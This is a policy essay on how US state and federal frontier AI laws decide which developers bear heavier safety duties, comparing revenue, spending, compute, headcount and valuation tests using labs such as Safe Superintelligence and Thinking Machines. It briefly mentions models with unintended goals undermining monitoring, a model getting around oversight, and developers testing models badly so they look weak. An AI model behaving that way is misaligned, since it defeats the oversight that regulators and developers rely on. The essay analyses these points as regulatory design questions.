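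This is a serious objection to a low compute line, but it does little to support a revenue exemption. A startup that trains a model with 10^27 operations is a frontier company by Sacks's own standard, whatever its sales. A higher compute line would address much of his concern without a test of firm size. In a 2023 summary of workshops on frontier AI rules, the policy researchers Toner and Fist noted that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so rules aimed at them "would automatically exempt smaller developers". They preferred a definition of the frontier that moves as the field advances, but under that definition an older model would eventually fall outside the rules even if it were still as dangerous.

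The complaint that incumbents support regulation to burden smaller rivals fits the state laws poorly, because the laws' expensive duties fall on the incumbents. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, whose audits apply only to large developers. The American Innovators Network, a trade group tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. Startup investors may still fear that a later legislature will lower the threshold, or that their most successful companies will eventually cross it.

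Bradford treats the effect on competition as secondary. Large companies also buy machinery and distribute goods more cheaply, and economists don't usually ask governments to compensate small firms for that. In his view, an exemption is efficient only if it increases the rule's net benefit. Lost competition can count as one of the rule's costs, but someone has to estimate it and weigh it against the expected harm. Concentration can also help a regulator. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) suggests that four or five national dry-cleaning companies might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small ones.

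Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That preference fits badly with his concern for startups. Lawsuits do least to deter firms with too few assets to pay damages, and Kaplow notes that this gives such firms a socially inefficient advantage over competitors with more to lose. He cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries exposed to liability. If startups were exempt from safety duties and faced only lawsuits, risky AI work might move to them in the same way.

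### Fewer duties, or none

Regulators can also apply Bradford's formula to each duty separately. His example is a building code that requires elevators, flashing alarm lights and Braille signs. A large building might need all three, a medium-sized one only the lights and signs, and a very small one only the signs.

AI duties also differ in cost. Suppose incident reports and the short transparency report cost a small lab $50,000 a year and cut the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. They prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so they are worth having. If the remaining duties cost another $2 million and cut the chance by a further 1 in 20,000, they prevent only $500,000 of expected harm. The lab should then be exempt from the remaining duties but not the basic ones, which is the moderate version. The strong version, which exempts the lab from both, holds only if the basic duties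 also cost more than the harm they prevent.

The basic duties in the state laws probably don't impose heavy fixed costs on small labs, since the transparency report is brief and incident reporting costs little until there is an incident. Fixed costs are therefore a good reason to exempt small labs from an annual audit, but not from every duty. The same is true of competition, because having to publish a page of product information is unlikely to drive a startup out of its market. Lighter duties may also work better in practice. In *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska conclude that easier compliance typically increases the net benefit of regulating small businesses, partly because more of them comply. They also warn that tiered rules can discourage firms from growing.

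The shortage of experts also supports only the moderate version. Toner and Fist gave regulatory agencies' lack of AI capacity as one reason not to impose demanding requirements yet. They advised first giving the government a better view of the frontier, for example through a registry of large models. An agency with ten specialists might sensibly assign nine of them to the largest developers, but it can't make that choice well if small labs never have to disclose that they have trained a frontier model. The agency also doesn't need an exemption to set priorities, because it can apply a duty to everyone and inspect the biggest companies most often. It would still have to check small labs sometimes. Kaplow cites a 2000 study by Becker and Henderson suggesting that production shifted to new, small plants that US air-quality officials rarely inspected, and that this contributed to worse air.

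Limited reach is the only argument that could justify exempting small developers from all duties. If a model could do harm only through its users, a lab with almost no users would create almost no risk, and even a $50,000 duty might be wasteful. But a model can also do harm if it is stolen, if its weights are published, or if there is an accident inside the lab. Even where harm does depend on users, the law needs a suitable measure of size. Bradford recommends using the quantity that the benefits of regulation grow with, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or tons emitted for a pollution rule. He accepts sales as a substitute if they track that quantity closely and are easier to observe. A frontier developer's sales roughly indicate how many people pay to use its models, but reveal little about how powerful an unreleased model is or how well the company guards it.

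## The case for measuring a developer by its spending on AI

A developer pays for chips, electricity and researchers long before it has a model to sell. Its spending can therefore show that it is building something powerful while its revenue is still close to zero. A spending test places heavier duties on companies that spend more than a set amount on AI. People who favor it agree that small startups should have lighter rules, but they judge a company's size by its AI spending instead of its revenue.

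Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Dean Ball wrote the paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House's science and technology office. Under what they call entity-based regulation, a company's characteristics determine whether it has legal duties, many of which concern how it runs itself. They prefer this to regulating individual models or uses of AI. They think regulating uses would burden far more businesses and come too late for dangers that arise during training.

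### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers do not come from any particular model. Suppose a developer guards a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds advanced models. Rules on how the developer handles its models would not have prevented the theft. Such rules also would not stop a new employee the company failed to vet from sabotaging its safety systems, or stop the company from quietly abolishing the internal body meant to catch such failures.

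Other dangers depend on what a model is combined with. A company might remove dangerous biological knowledge from its most capable AI agent but keep a weaker model that still has it. The two might be fairly safe separately but not together. If a company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the staff and software around the model. One failure can also lead to others, for example when a model with goals its developer did not intend helps build the next model or monitors the company's security.

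Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. AI developers, like banks, keep running and changing their systems after release.

Company-wide duties also avoid the problem of defining a new model. If a law requires a report for each new model, someone has to decide when a modified model counts as new. A law could instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems.

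These arguments support company-wide duties, but they don't show that spending is the right way to choose the companies. California already selects developers by compute and revenue, then regulates their internal governance, security and use of their own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine a model-based trigger with company-wide duties and keep many of the benefits. Their example of the stolen training method even counts against a spending test. A lab that had learned to train a frontier model for a tenth of the usual cost would have a secret worth stealing, but its low spending might exempt it.

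### A trigger of $1 billion a year

The case for a spending test therefore depends on whether it identifies the right companies more reliably than the alternatives. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory language covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They call the figure illustrative and say a legislature could count only spending on compute.

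A test that counts planned spending covers companies early. A lab founded in January with a budget of $1.2 billion for the year would have duties immediately. Under California's revenue test, it would enter the upper tier the following January at the earliest, and later if its sales grew slowly.

They also expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow budgets more easily than training methods. Training compute is also becoming harder to define and count.

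The claim that a high spending threshold spares startups is true almost by definition if a startup is a company with a small budget. A startup with a billion-dollar AI budget would face the full duties, which is defensible because fixed compliance costs would be a small share of its spending. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.2 percent of a $1 billion AI budget but 10 percent of a $20 million one. A revenue test would treat those two labs identically if neither had any sales.

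### The incentive not to test

A legislature could base duties directly on dangerous capabilities, which would best fit the purpose of a catastrophic-risk law. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They also think such a trigger would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating what their models can do. A developer could avoid expensive duties by not running the tests that might trigger them.

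Suppose a test costs $200,000, the full duties cost $2 million, and the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the test will reveal a dangerous capability. Under a capability trigger, testing has an expected cost of $800,000, because there is a 30 percent chance that the developer will also have to pay for the duties. Under a spending trigger, the developer must pay for the duties whether or not it tests, so testing adds only $200,000. A developer that expects to gain $500,000 from knowing the result, perhaps by reassuring customers, would test under the spending trigger but not under the capability trigger. If it thinks the chance of a dangerous result is 90 percent, the expected cost under the capability trigger rises to $2 million, so the capability trigger most discourages testing of the models that seem most likely to be dangerous.

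One reply is to require every developer above a compute threshold to run the tests, so that skipping them is itself a violation. Enforcing this would take inspections, but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, already includes inspections that can show whether a developer failed to run its evaluations.

A developer required to test its models could still test them badly, for instance by giving a model too little time or too few tools to succeed. Outside testers could reduce that problem. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations.

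Alternatively, the rules could impose the full duties on every frontier developer until its tests show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. Developers could then escape duties through testing, but they would have even more reason to make their models look weak, so outside checks would matter more.

These replies answer much of the objection if the government has enough skilled people to run or supervise the tests. A spending trigger doesn't entirely remove the incentive either, because a large developer's safety framework typically requires costly protections once a model reaches a stated capability. A company that already has the duties may still hope not to find that its model has reached that capability.

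In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that legislators might cautiously add duties for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. Such a rule could supplement a spending test. It would help most when outside researchers or customers discovered the danger, because then coverage would not depend on the developer's own tests.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal proposal, was introduced in July. It uses the same compute threshold as the states, then sorts frontier developers by revenue and "AI-related development expenditures". Both figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

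| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, including risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
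| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organization |

The large tier's spending threshold is $1 billion over three years, which averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. But the bill counts only past spending, so a new lab that spends $100 million a month from January would not reach the threshold until the end of October. If it also had enough revenue, it would become a large developer on November 1 and have 90 days to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's language would have covered it from the start of the year.

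The lowest tier is stricter than its state equivalents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer must include risk assessments in its transparency reports, while California requires those assessments only from large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

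The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The ban on lowering them protects startups from a regulator who might otherwise extend the heavy duties to smaller and smaller companies. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds and publish a decision on whether to raise them. Raising them makes sense when inflation or cheaper computing brings in developers who pose little risk.

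Falling costs can create the opposite problem. Suppose the cost of building a model with a given dangerous capability halves every year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in three years, and its developer could stay far below the spending line. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider gains in efficiency and to set thresholds that include the developers who present catastrophic risk, but if those developers fall below the line, only Congress could bring them into the tier. ARI's blueprint avoids part of this problem by letting the regulator adjust the compute threshold without limiting it to increases.

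Representative Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version, unlike the July one, would not override stronger state laws, and that Representative Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Their article does not discuss the size tiers, so the July figures may not apply to the new version.

### Why "and" and "or" matter

In Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, Franklin praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". Spending is only half of the test for the large tier. A developer must also have more than $50 million in revenue, so a lab that has spent $5 billion but has no revenue stays in the lowest tier.

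Requiring a second condition can only shrink the group of companies that a test covers. In the large tier, the revenue condition affects only developers that have already spent at least $1 billion. Such companies can presumably afford a safety framework and an audit, so the condition does little for struggling startups and mainly exempts pre-revenue labs.

The July bill also shares a gap with the state laws. It requires only large developers to report on the risks of internal use, so a lab that kept its model in-house and sold almost nothing would be exempt, even though the requirement is most relevant to that kind of lab.

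When a test joins two conditions with "or", meeting either one is enough. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* raised this possibility on July 7, 2025, the day Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper. It offered, as examples, annual revenue of about $100 million "or" annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion, and invited startups to comment. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* treated these examples as the proposed thresholds. The "or" could have joined two conditions in one test or separated two tests that a legislature might choose between.

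In a policy framework that June, Anthropic (2026) removed the ambiguity by recommending that rules cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the same test. California had taken its original $100 million revenue figure from the 2025 proposal but left out the spending alternative. If its legislators had adopted both, joined by "or", a frontier developer spending $1 billion a year would have the full duties in California even with no customers.

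The table below applies five tests to four invented developers, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The figures are annual and have been steady for three years. The first three developers each spend at least $100 million of their AI budget on training.

| Developer | California SB 53, upper tier | Ball and Ramakrishnan | FRONTIER Act (July), large tier | Anthropic, June 2026 | ARI |
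|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with no revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Startup with $60 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retail group with $20 billion in revenue, $100 million of it from AI, and $250 million in AI spending | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lab with $5 million in revenue and $80 million in AI spending | No | No | No | No | No |

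ARI's test covers the most developers because its spending threshold is low, at $100 million a year on training, and it has no revenue condition. Anthropic's test excludes the retail group only because it counts revenue from AI alone.

None of the tests would impose the heavier duties on the last lab. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have a lower tier, so the lab would still have to report incidents under them. The other three tests would exempt it entirely, although it has trained a frontier model.

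### Finding and counting the money

Officials can't easily see what a private company spends on AI. Public companies publish research budgets, but those may not list AI separately. Large developers must register under the FRONTIER Act, but each company would first have to decide for itself that it had crossed the threshold. Fundraising announcements and chip orders would give officials some clues. Planned spending is harder to verify, because a company can change its plans or avoid writing them down. A law could help by requiring every frontier developer, even one that thinks it is below the threshold, to certify its AI spending each year.

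Accounting rules could cause further disputes. Suppose a lab pays $1.2 billion for chips that it expects to use for four years. Its accounts may record $300 million of the cost each year, or $900 million over three years. The FRONTIER Act counts money paid or incurred however the company books it, so the whole $1.2 billion would count at once if the lab used the chips only for development. If half their use were serving customers, the lab could argue that only $600 million counted. Any formula for dividing the cost would still give companies near the threshold a reason to label more of it as serving customers. Computing time that an investor provides in exchange for shares could cause a similar dispute, since the lab may pay no cash for it.

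Ball's draft statute would count spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and exclude general overhead. This simplifies the bookkeeping, but a data center that devoted 45 percent of its work to research might not count at all, while one that devoted 55 percent might count in full.

Companies could also divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that this kind of avoidance would be easy to spot with only a few firms at the frontier. The definition of an affiliate still matters. The July FRONTIER Act refers to control "through an intermediary", which read literally leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, but if a court read it literally, a company could avoid the duties by splitting its spending among subsidiaries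 it owns directly. Ball's draft covers both direct and indirect control and sets the threshold at 25 percent of voting interests, so a large company could not avoid the duties by funding a startup in which it held a 30 percent voting stake. However, an independent startup could become subject to the full duties because of who invested in it.

The FRONTIER Act's definition counts spending on security and evaluation, so a lab spending $980 million that added a $30 million security program would cross the threshold because of its precautions. Excluding safety spending would fix this, though developers could then try to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

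The most serious weakness of a spending test is that a dangerous model may be cheap to build, which better accounting cannot fix. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the test could miss many dangerous developers if powerful capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate entity-based law might cover these companies if there were only a few. If there were many, governments might consider strict controls on who may use or possess powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such controls would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they do not have a very good answer.

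Lowering the spending threshold would help only up to a point. Few companies spend $1 billion on AI for ordinary purposes, so a threshold at that level would mostly cover developers of very powerful models. A $50 million threshold would also cover many companies whose models pose little danger, and the law would need a compute threshold or capability tests to distinguish the two groups.

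## Whether revenue, headcount and valuation pick out the right companies

Spending tests are still proposals. In the three state laws, revenue alone determines whether a developer has heavier or lighter duties. The other familiar measures of company size are headcount and valuation. All three work poorly for a company with billions of dollars, a few dozen employees and nothing to sell.

### Safe Superintelligence

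Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company has no revenue and says it will make one product, a safe superintelligence. As of November 14, 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) had found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from SSI. An SSI investor said in August that a launch was imminent, but none followed.

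Investors have still put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence (SSI). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* counts $8 billion from three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The companies did not disclose the last figure, which Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, attributes to a person briefed on the deal. Other sources give different totals. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites a database that put the total at $7 billion before Nvidia invested, which would make it about $12 billion now.

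SSI has roughly 50 employees. It said its research had become "worth scaling", so it would use Nvidia's investment to multiply its computing power tenfold within 12 months, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). It has not said how much computing power it had before the investment.

Nobody outside the company knows whether SSI has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It could certainly have paid to, since it had raised $3 billion before the Nvidia deal. That much training takes about 28 million hours on a chip performing 10^15 operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost about $56 million, or $140 million if the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed. But SSI's remark about scaling suggests that it spent its first two years on smaller experiments. If so, it may become a frontier developer only when it begins a large run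 on the new hardware. Even then, the law would not require SSI to tell California that the run had started.

### What a lab owes if it releases nothing

Suppose SSI trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house. California requires the short transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. SSI could therefore let Nvidia's engineers test the model for months without publishing the report.

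The safety framework and the regular summaries of internal risk apply only to large frontier developers. SSI would therefore not have to explain how it secures unreleased weights or how it would notice a model getting around oversight. These parts of the framework matter most for a lab that has released no models.

SSI would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights but had not yet hurt anyone with the model, SSI would not have to report the theft itself.

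SSI would also have to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It publishes almost nothing, but it has made at least one relevant promise. Its website, as quoted by Fortune (2025), says it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". If SSI were a frontier developer and its safety work had fallen badly behind, the attorney general might call that statement materially false. The law would allow SSI to defend itself by showing that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general could not seek a civil penalty in any case, because SSI is below the revenue line.

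The whistleblower rules are probably the most useful duties left, but they protect only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. At a company with 50 employees, that may be a few people, and management could easily guess which of them had spoken up.

New York would require even less than California of a lab that released nothing. It has no whistleblower rules like California's, so the lab would have to do little beyond reporting incidents and being honest. The state's original test, which MultiState described, was based on compute costs and would have applied whether or not the lab had sales. The European rules mostly bind companies that place a model on the European market, so they would also largely miss a lab that released nothing.

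A lab that sells nothing will never have the revenue that triggers California's duties on internal use, even though theft, sabotage and loss of control can happen before a model is released. There is a reasonable argument for delaying other duties until release, since customers cannot misuse a model before they have access to it, and a summary of its supported languages would help nobody before then.

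### Five young labs under the main tests

SSI is one of several young companies that famous researchers founded with very large sums of money. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares six of these companies, which differ considerably.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It has raised a confirmed $2 billion, sells a service for customizing models, and released an open-weights model called Inkling in July 2026. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* reports annualized revenue above $100 million by September. (Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

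Reflection AI has raised about $4.6 billion and employs around 230 people. It released an open-weights model, Beam 1.0, in October. FutureSearch says the company pays roughly $150 million a month to rent computing power from SpaceX, under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver, has raised $1.1 billion, and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March. They are the largest recent entrants with closed funding rounds, and neither is known to have significant sales.

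The table checks these labs against four tests for heavier duties and against the European Union's general definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. That definition requires fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The EU uses it to decide which companies get subsidies and lighter rules, but the systemic-risk duties for AI models have no size tier. The answers assume that each lab has passed the relevant compute threshold, although whether it has is not publicly known for any of them. Most spending figures are also private, so many entries are estimates.

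| Lab | California: revenue above $500 million | FRONTIER Act (July), large tier | Ball and Ramakrishnan, or Anthropic: spending above $1 billion a year | ARI: $100 million a year on training | Small or medium-sized by the EU definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | Probably | Very likely | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | No | Possibly | Probably from 2027 | Very likely | Probably |
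| Reflection AI | No | Probably not | Probably | Very likely | Yes, for now |
| Ineffable Intelligence | No | No | Probably not | Possibly | Probably |
| AMI Labs | No | No | Probably not | Possibly | Probably |

California's revenue test would put all five companies in the lower tier if they have trained frontier models. That includes both a lab renting computing power at a rate of $1.8 billion a year and one with about $1 billion in total. The draft Great American AI Act, with its $50 million floor, would probably have exempted all of them except Thinking Machines from any duties.

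A spending test separates these companies better. Reflection's SpaceX lease alone would cost $1.05 billion from June through December. SSI would pass $1 billion in one year if it spent a fifth of Nvidia's reported investment. Ineffable and AMI could pass it only by spending nearly everything they have raised.

Thinking Machines is the hardest company to classify. To be covered by the July FRONTIER Act, it would need both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. If its sales rose steadily from nothing in October 2025 to an annual rate of $100 million by September 2026, it had earned about $46 million by then and passed $50 million within weeks. Its spending so far is unknown, but FutureSearch reports that it has committed to deploying at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems starting in early 2027. A cluster of that size costs tens of billions of dollars.

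The EU definition fails for a different reason. A company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so SSI's zero turnover is enough, even though its billions in assets far exceed the €43 million limit. Companies have this choice because a wholesaler may have high sales and few assets, while a manufacturer may have the reverse. The rule was not designed for a company with enormous assets and no sales. Requiring companies to meet both limits would exclude all five labs, but also many of the wholesalers and manufacturers that the definition is meant to help.

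Rich investors do not change these results unless they take control. If SSI was worth $32 billion before Nvidia's investment, $5 billion bought about 13.5 percent of it. That stake is well below the control that California's affiliate rule requires, and below the 25 percent at which the EU starts adding a share of an investor's figures. Nvidia's revenue therefore doesn't count as SSI's. The same question will arise for Discovery Loop, a lab that the longtime Google engineer Jeff Dean co-founded in August 2026, because Google is a founding investor and supplies its computing power. If Google controlled it, Discovery Loop would be a large developer from the day it started training a frontier model.

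### The revenue line applied to earlier labs

The state laws are too new to have a track record, but their revenue threshold can be compared with the history of companies now at the frontier. This comparison has to leave out the compute threshold, because even the leading models of earlier years may fall below it. For example, outside estimates put GPT-4, the most capable model of its day, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the legal threshold.

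OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Press reports put the company's 2022 revenue at about $28 million and its loss at about $540 million. By California's measure, OpenAI would have been a small developer while it trained, internally tested and released the model. Its revenue passed $500 million in 2023, so it would have entered the upper tier in January 2024, 17 months after it finished training GPT-4.

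A spending test might not have worked better. OpenAI's revenue and loss imply total costs of about $570 million in 2022, well short of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. ARI's threshold of $100 million in training spending probably would have covered OpenAI, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than that.

Anthropic's case is closer. The company has said that its annualized revenue reached about $1 billion at the start of 2025, after growing roughly tenfold in a year. That sounds like twice the threshold, but the law counts what a company earned over the whole preceding year. With steady exponential growth:

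Revenue over the year = (final rate − starting rate) ÷ ln(final rate ÷ starting rate)

If Anthropic's annualized revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $100 million to $1 billion over a year, it took in about $390 million that year ($900 million ÷ 2.3), so it would probably have stayed in the lower tier throughout 2025. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Even so, it would have had no legal duty to publish a safety framework. Anthropic already had one voluntarily, so nothing was lost, but another company might not have. The $100 million threshold in SB 53's July 2025 draft would have covered Anthropic in 2025, though it would still have missed OpenAI in 2022.

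xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how much can depend on the owner. In February 2025 investors had last valued it at about $51 billion, and Fortune reported talks at $75 billion. That month it released Grok 3, which outside estimates place above 10^26 operations. Press reports a few months later had it expecting about $500 million in revenue for all of 2025, so its own sales the year before must have been much lower. On those sales alone it would have been a small developer with one of the world's largest computing clusters.

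But xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026, and both had far more than $500 million in revenue. Musk controlled all three companies even before the mergers, and California counts the revenue of companies under common control. xAI would therefore probably have been in the upper tier from the beginning, while an independent startup with the same cluster and model would not have been.

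### What each measure gets right and wrong

SB 53 suggests some standards for judging a measure. When California's Department of Technology advises on the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Revenue does well on the first two. A developer knows last year's sales before it starts training, accountants calculate them by common rules, and officials do not have to decide which expenses count as AI research. Revenue is easy to verify for listed companies, which must publish audited accounts, but most young labs are private. FutureSearch found no credible estimate of Thinking Machines' revenue until September 2026, and came across a web page with a made-up figure of $1.2 million for SSI's revenue. A regulator could demand a private lab's accounts, but it would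 first have to know that the lab was a frontier developer.

Revenue is a poor guide to how widely a model is used when its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can run Inkling without paying Thinking Machines, and the company keeps only a cut when others host the model, so its revenue could stay modest even if Inkling were widely used.

Revenue can also put the wrong companies in the upper tier. About 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and hardly any of them were developing advanced AI. The compute threshold keeps nearly all of them out for now. But as training gets cheaper, a retailer or an insurer may cross it with a model meant for its own staff, and would immediately have the full duties. A company with high sales can't necessarily afford those duties easily. A food distributor with $600 million in sales and a 2 percent profit margin earns $12 million a year,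 so duties costing $2 million would take a sixth of its profit. SSI could pay the same bill for decades out of the money it has raised. Counting only AI revenue would keep the distributor out of the upper tier, but it would still leave SSI out too.

Headcount is also simple and easy to check from payroll records. It made sense when a company needed many people to do something dangerous on a large scale. Frontier AI needs chips more than people, and SSI's founders have built the company on that idea. Levy wrote after the Nvidia deal that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer". By FutureSearch's figures, SSI has raised about $160 million per employee and Reflection about $20 million. A limit of 250 staff treats both as small businesses. Reflection has grown in a year from about 60 people to 20 short of that limit, but the EU changes a company's status only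 after it has exceeded the limits for two accounting years in a row. Lowering the limit to 40 would bring SSI under the rules, but the exemption would then cover so few companies capable of training a frontier model that it would hardly be worth having. Outsiders also can't be sure of the count. LinkedIn listed 33 people at SSI in July, while Globes reported more than 50 the following month.

Valuation is the only one of the three measures that would have identified SSI as a large company. Investors pay for what they think a lab will become, so its valuation can rise years before its sales do. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in seven months, though it had no product. But a private company has a definite price only when it sells shares, and it doesn't have to disclose that price. Nvidia's investment in July came with no public valuation, so the latest public figure is still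 $32 billion, which is more than a year and a half old.

A lab's valuation can change quickly, as Thinking Machines shows. Investors valued it at about $12 billion in July 2025. That November it was discussing a valuation of $50 billion, but the talks reportedly collapsed after three co-founders left. In August 2026 existing shareholders were selling at prices that implied $13.5 billion. By September the company was in talks again, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Under a $20 billion threshold, the company's duties would depend on whether a valuation still being negotiated counted. A general fall in technology shares could also release a lab from its duties even though its models were just as dangerous as before.

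The total a company has raised would be a steadier measure. It never falls, it reflects how much computing power a lab can buy, and it avoids disputes over what the company is worth. A lab would know the figure before training. Outsiders can't reliably find it, as the conflicting totals for SSI show. But a company's lawyers keep exact records of its share sales, which the company could certify to the state. The rule would miss a lab that sold no shares because a rich founder paid for it.

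### How long the mistakes last

Defenders of the revenue line can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, the companies that matter most today, all pass it easily. A successful lab's sales also tend to grow very fast, so a company that wrongly falls below the line at first should not stay there long. OpenAI would have crossed it less than a year after releasing GPT-4.

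That history comes from two of the fastest-growing companies ever and may not repeat. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection is $60 million in annualized revenue at the end of 2027. Even if its sales then grew tenfold every year, as Anthropic's did, its revenue for 2028 would be only about $235 million. It would pass $500 million during 2029 and enter the upper tier in January 2030, more than three years after releasing its first large model. Thinking Machines, forecast at $360 million for the end of 2027, would enter the tier in January 2029 if its sales then tripled in a year, and SSI would never enter it without a product.

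A better defense is that these labs are still behind. Inkling ranked thirteenth among about a hundred models when it came out, and Beam 1.0 scored 30 on an index where fifth place required 54. FutureSearch expects Reflection and Thinking Machines to reach the frontier around 2031 or 2032. If that is right, exempting them from the heavier duties reduces safety only a little for now, and legislators have time to change the threshold. Scores on general benchmarks are only weak evidence about specific dangers such as help with biological weapons.

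There is no such evidence for SSI. FutureSearch's median forecast for its first frontier model is April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039, and the forecasters had no model to test. If developers could also qualify for the upper tier without meeting the revenue test, for example by spending $1 billion a year on AI or having raised $2 billion, SSI would be in that tier as soon as it became a frontier developer.

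## Whether dangerous models can be trained below the legal compute and spending lines

A lab that trains a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the three state laws, however rich it is, so the dispute over how to measure a firm's size doesn't affect it. A spending test wouldn't cover the lab either if the model cost less than the threshold.

### Why legislators count operations

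Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, also gives practical reasons for basing a legal threshold on training compute. It is a single quantity that officials can check, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, so duties can apply during training, when theft or loss of control is already possible. Because large training runs are expensive, most small firms also stay below the line without a separate exemption.

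The same paper warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute line will miss models as capable as those it once covered. California's legislators tried to account for this in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version replaced that clause with the $100 million cost requirement, so it would have excluded the cheap, powerful models that the earlier version included. SB 53 has neither provision. Europe's line is easier to update because the European Commission can change it as algorithms improve.

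### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips are, how much of that speed the developer actually gets (utilization), and what an hour on a chip costs:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price

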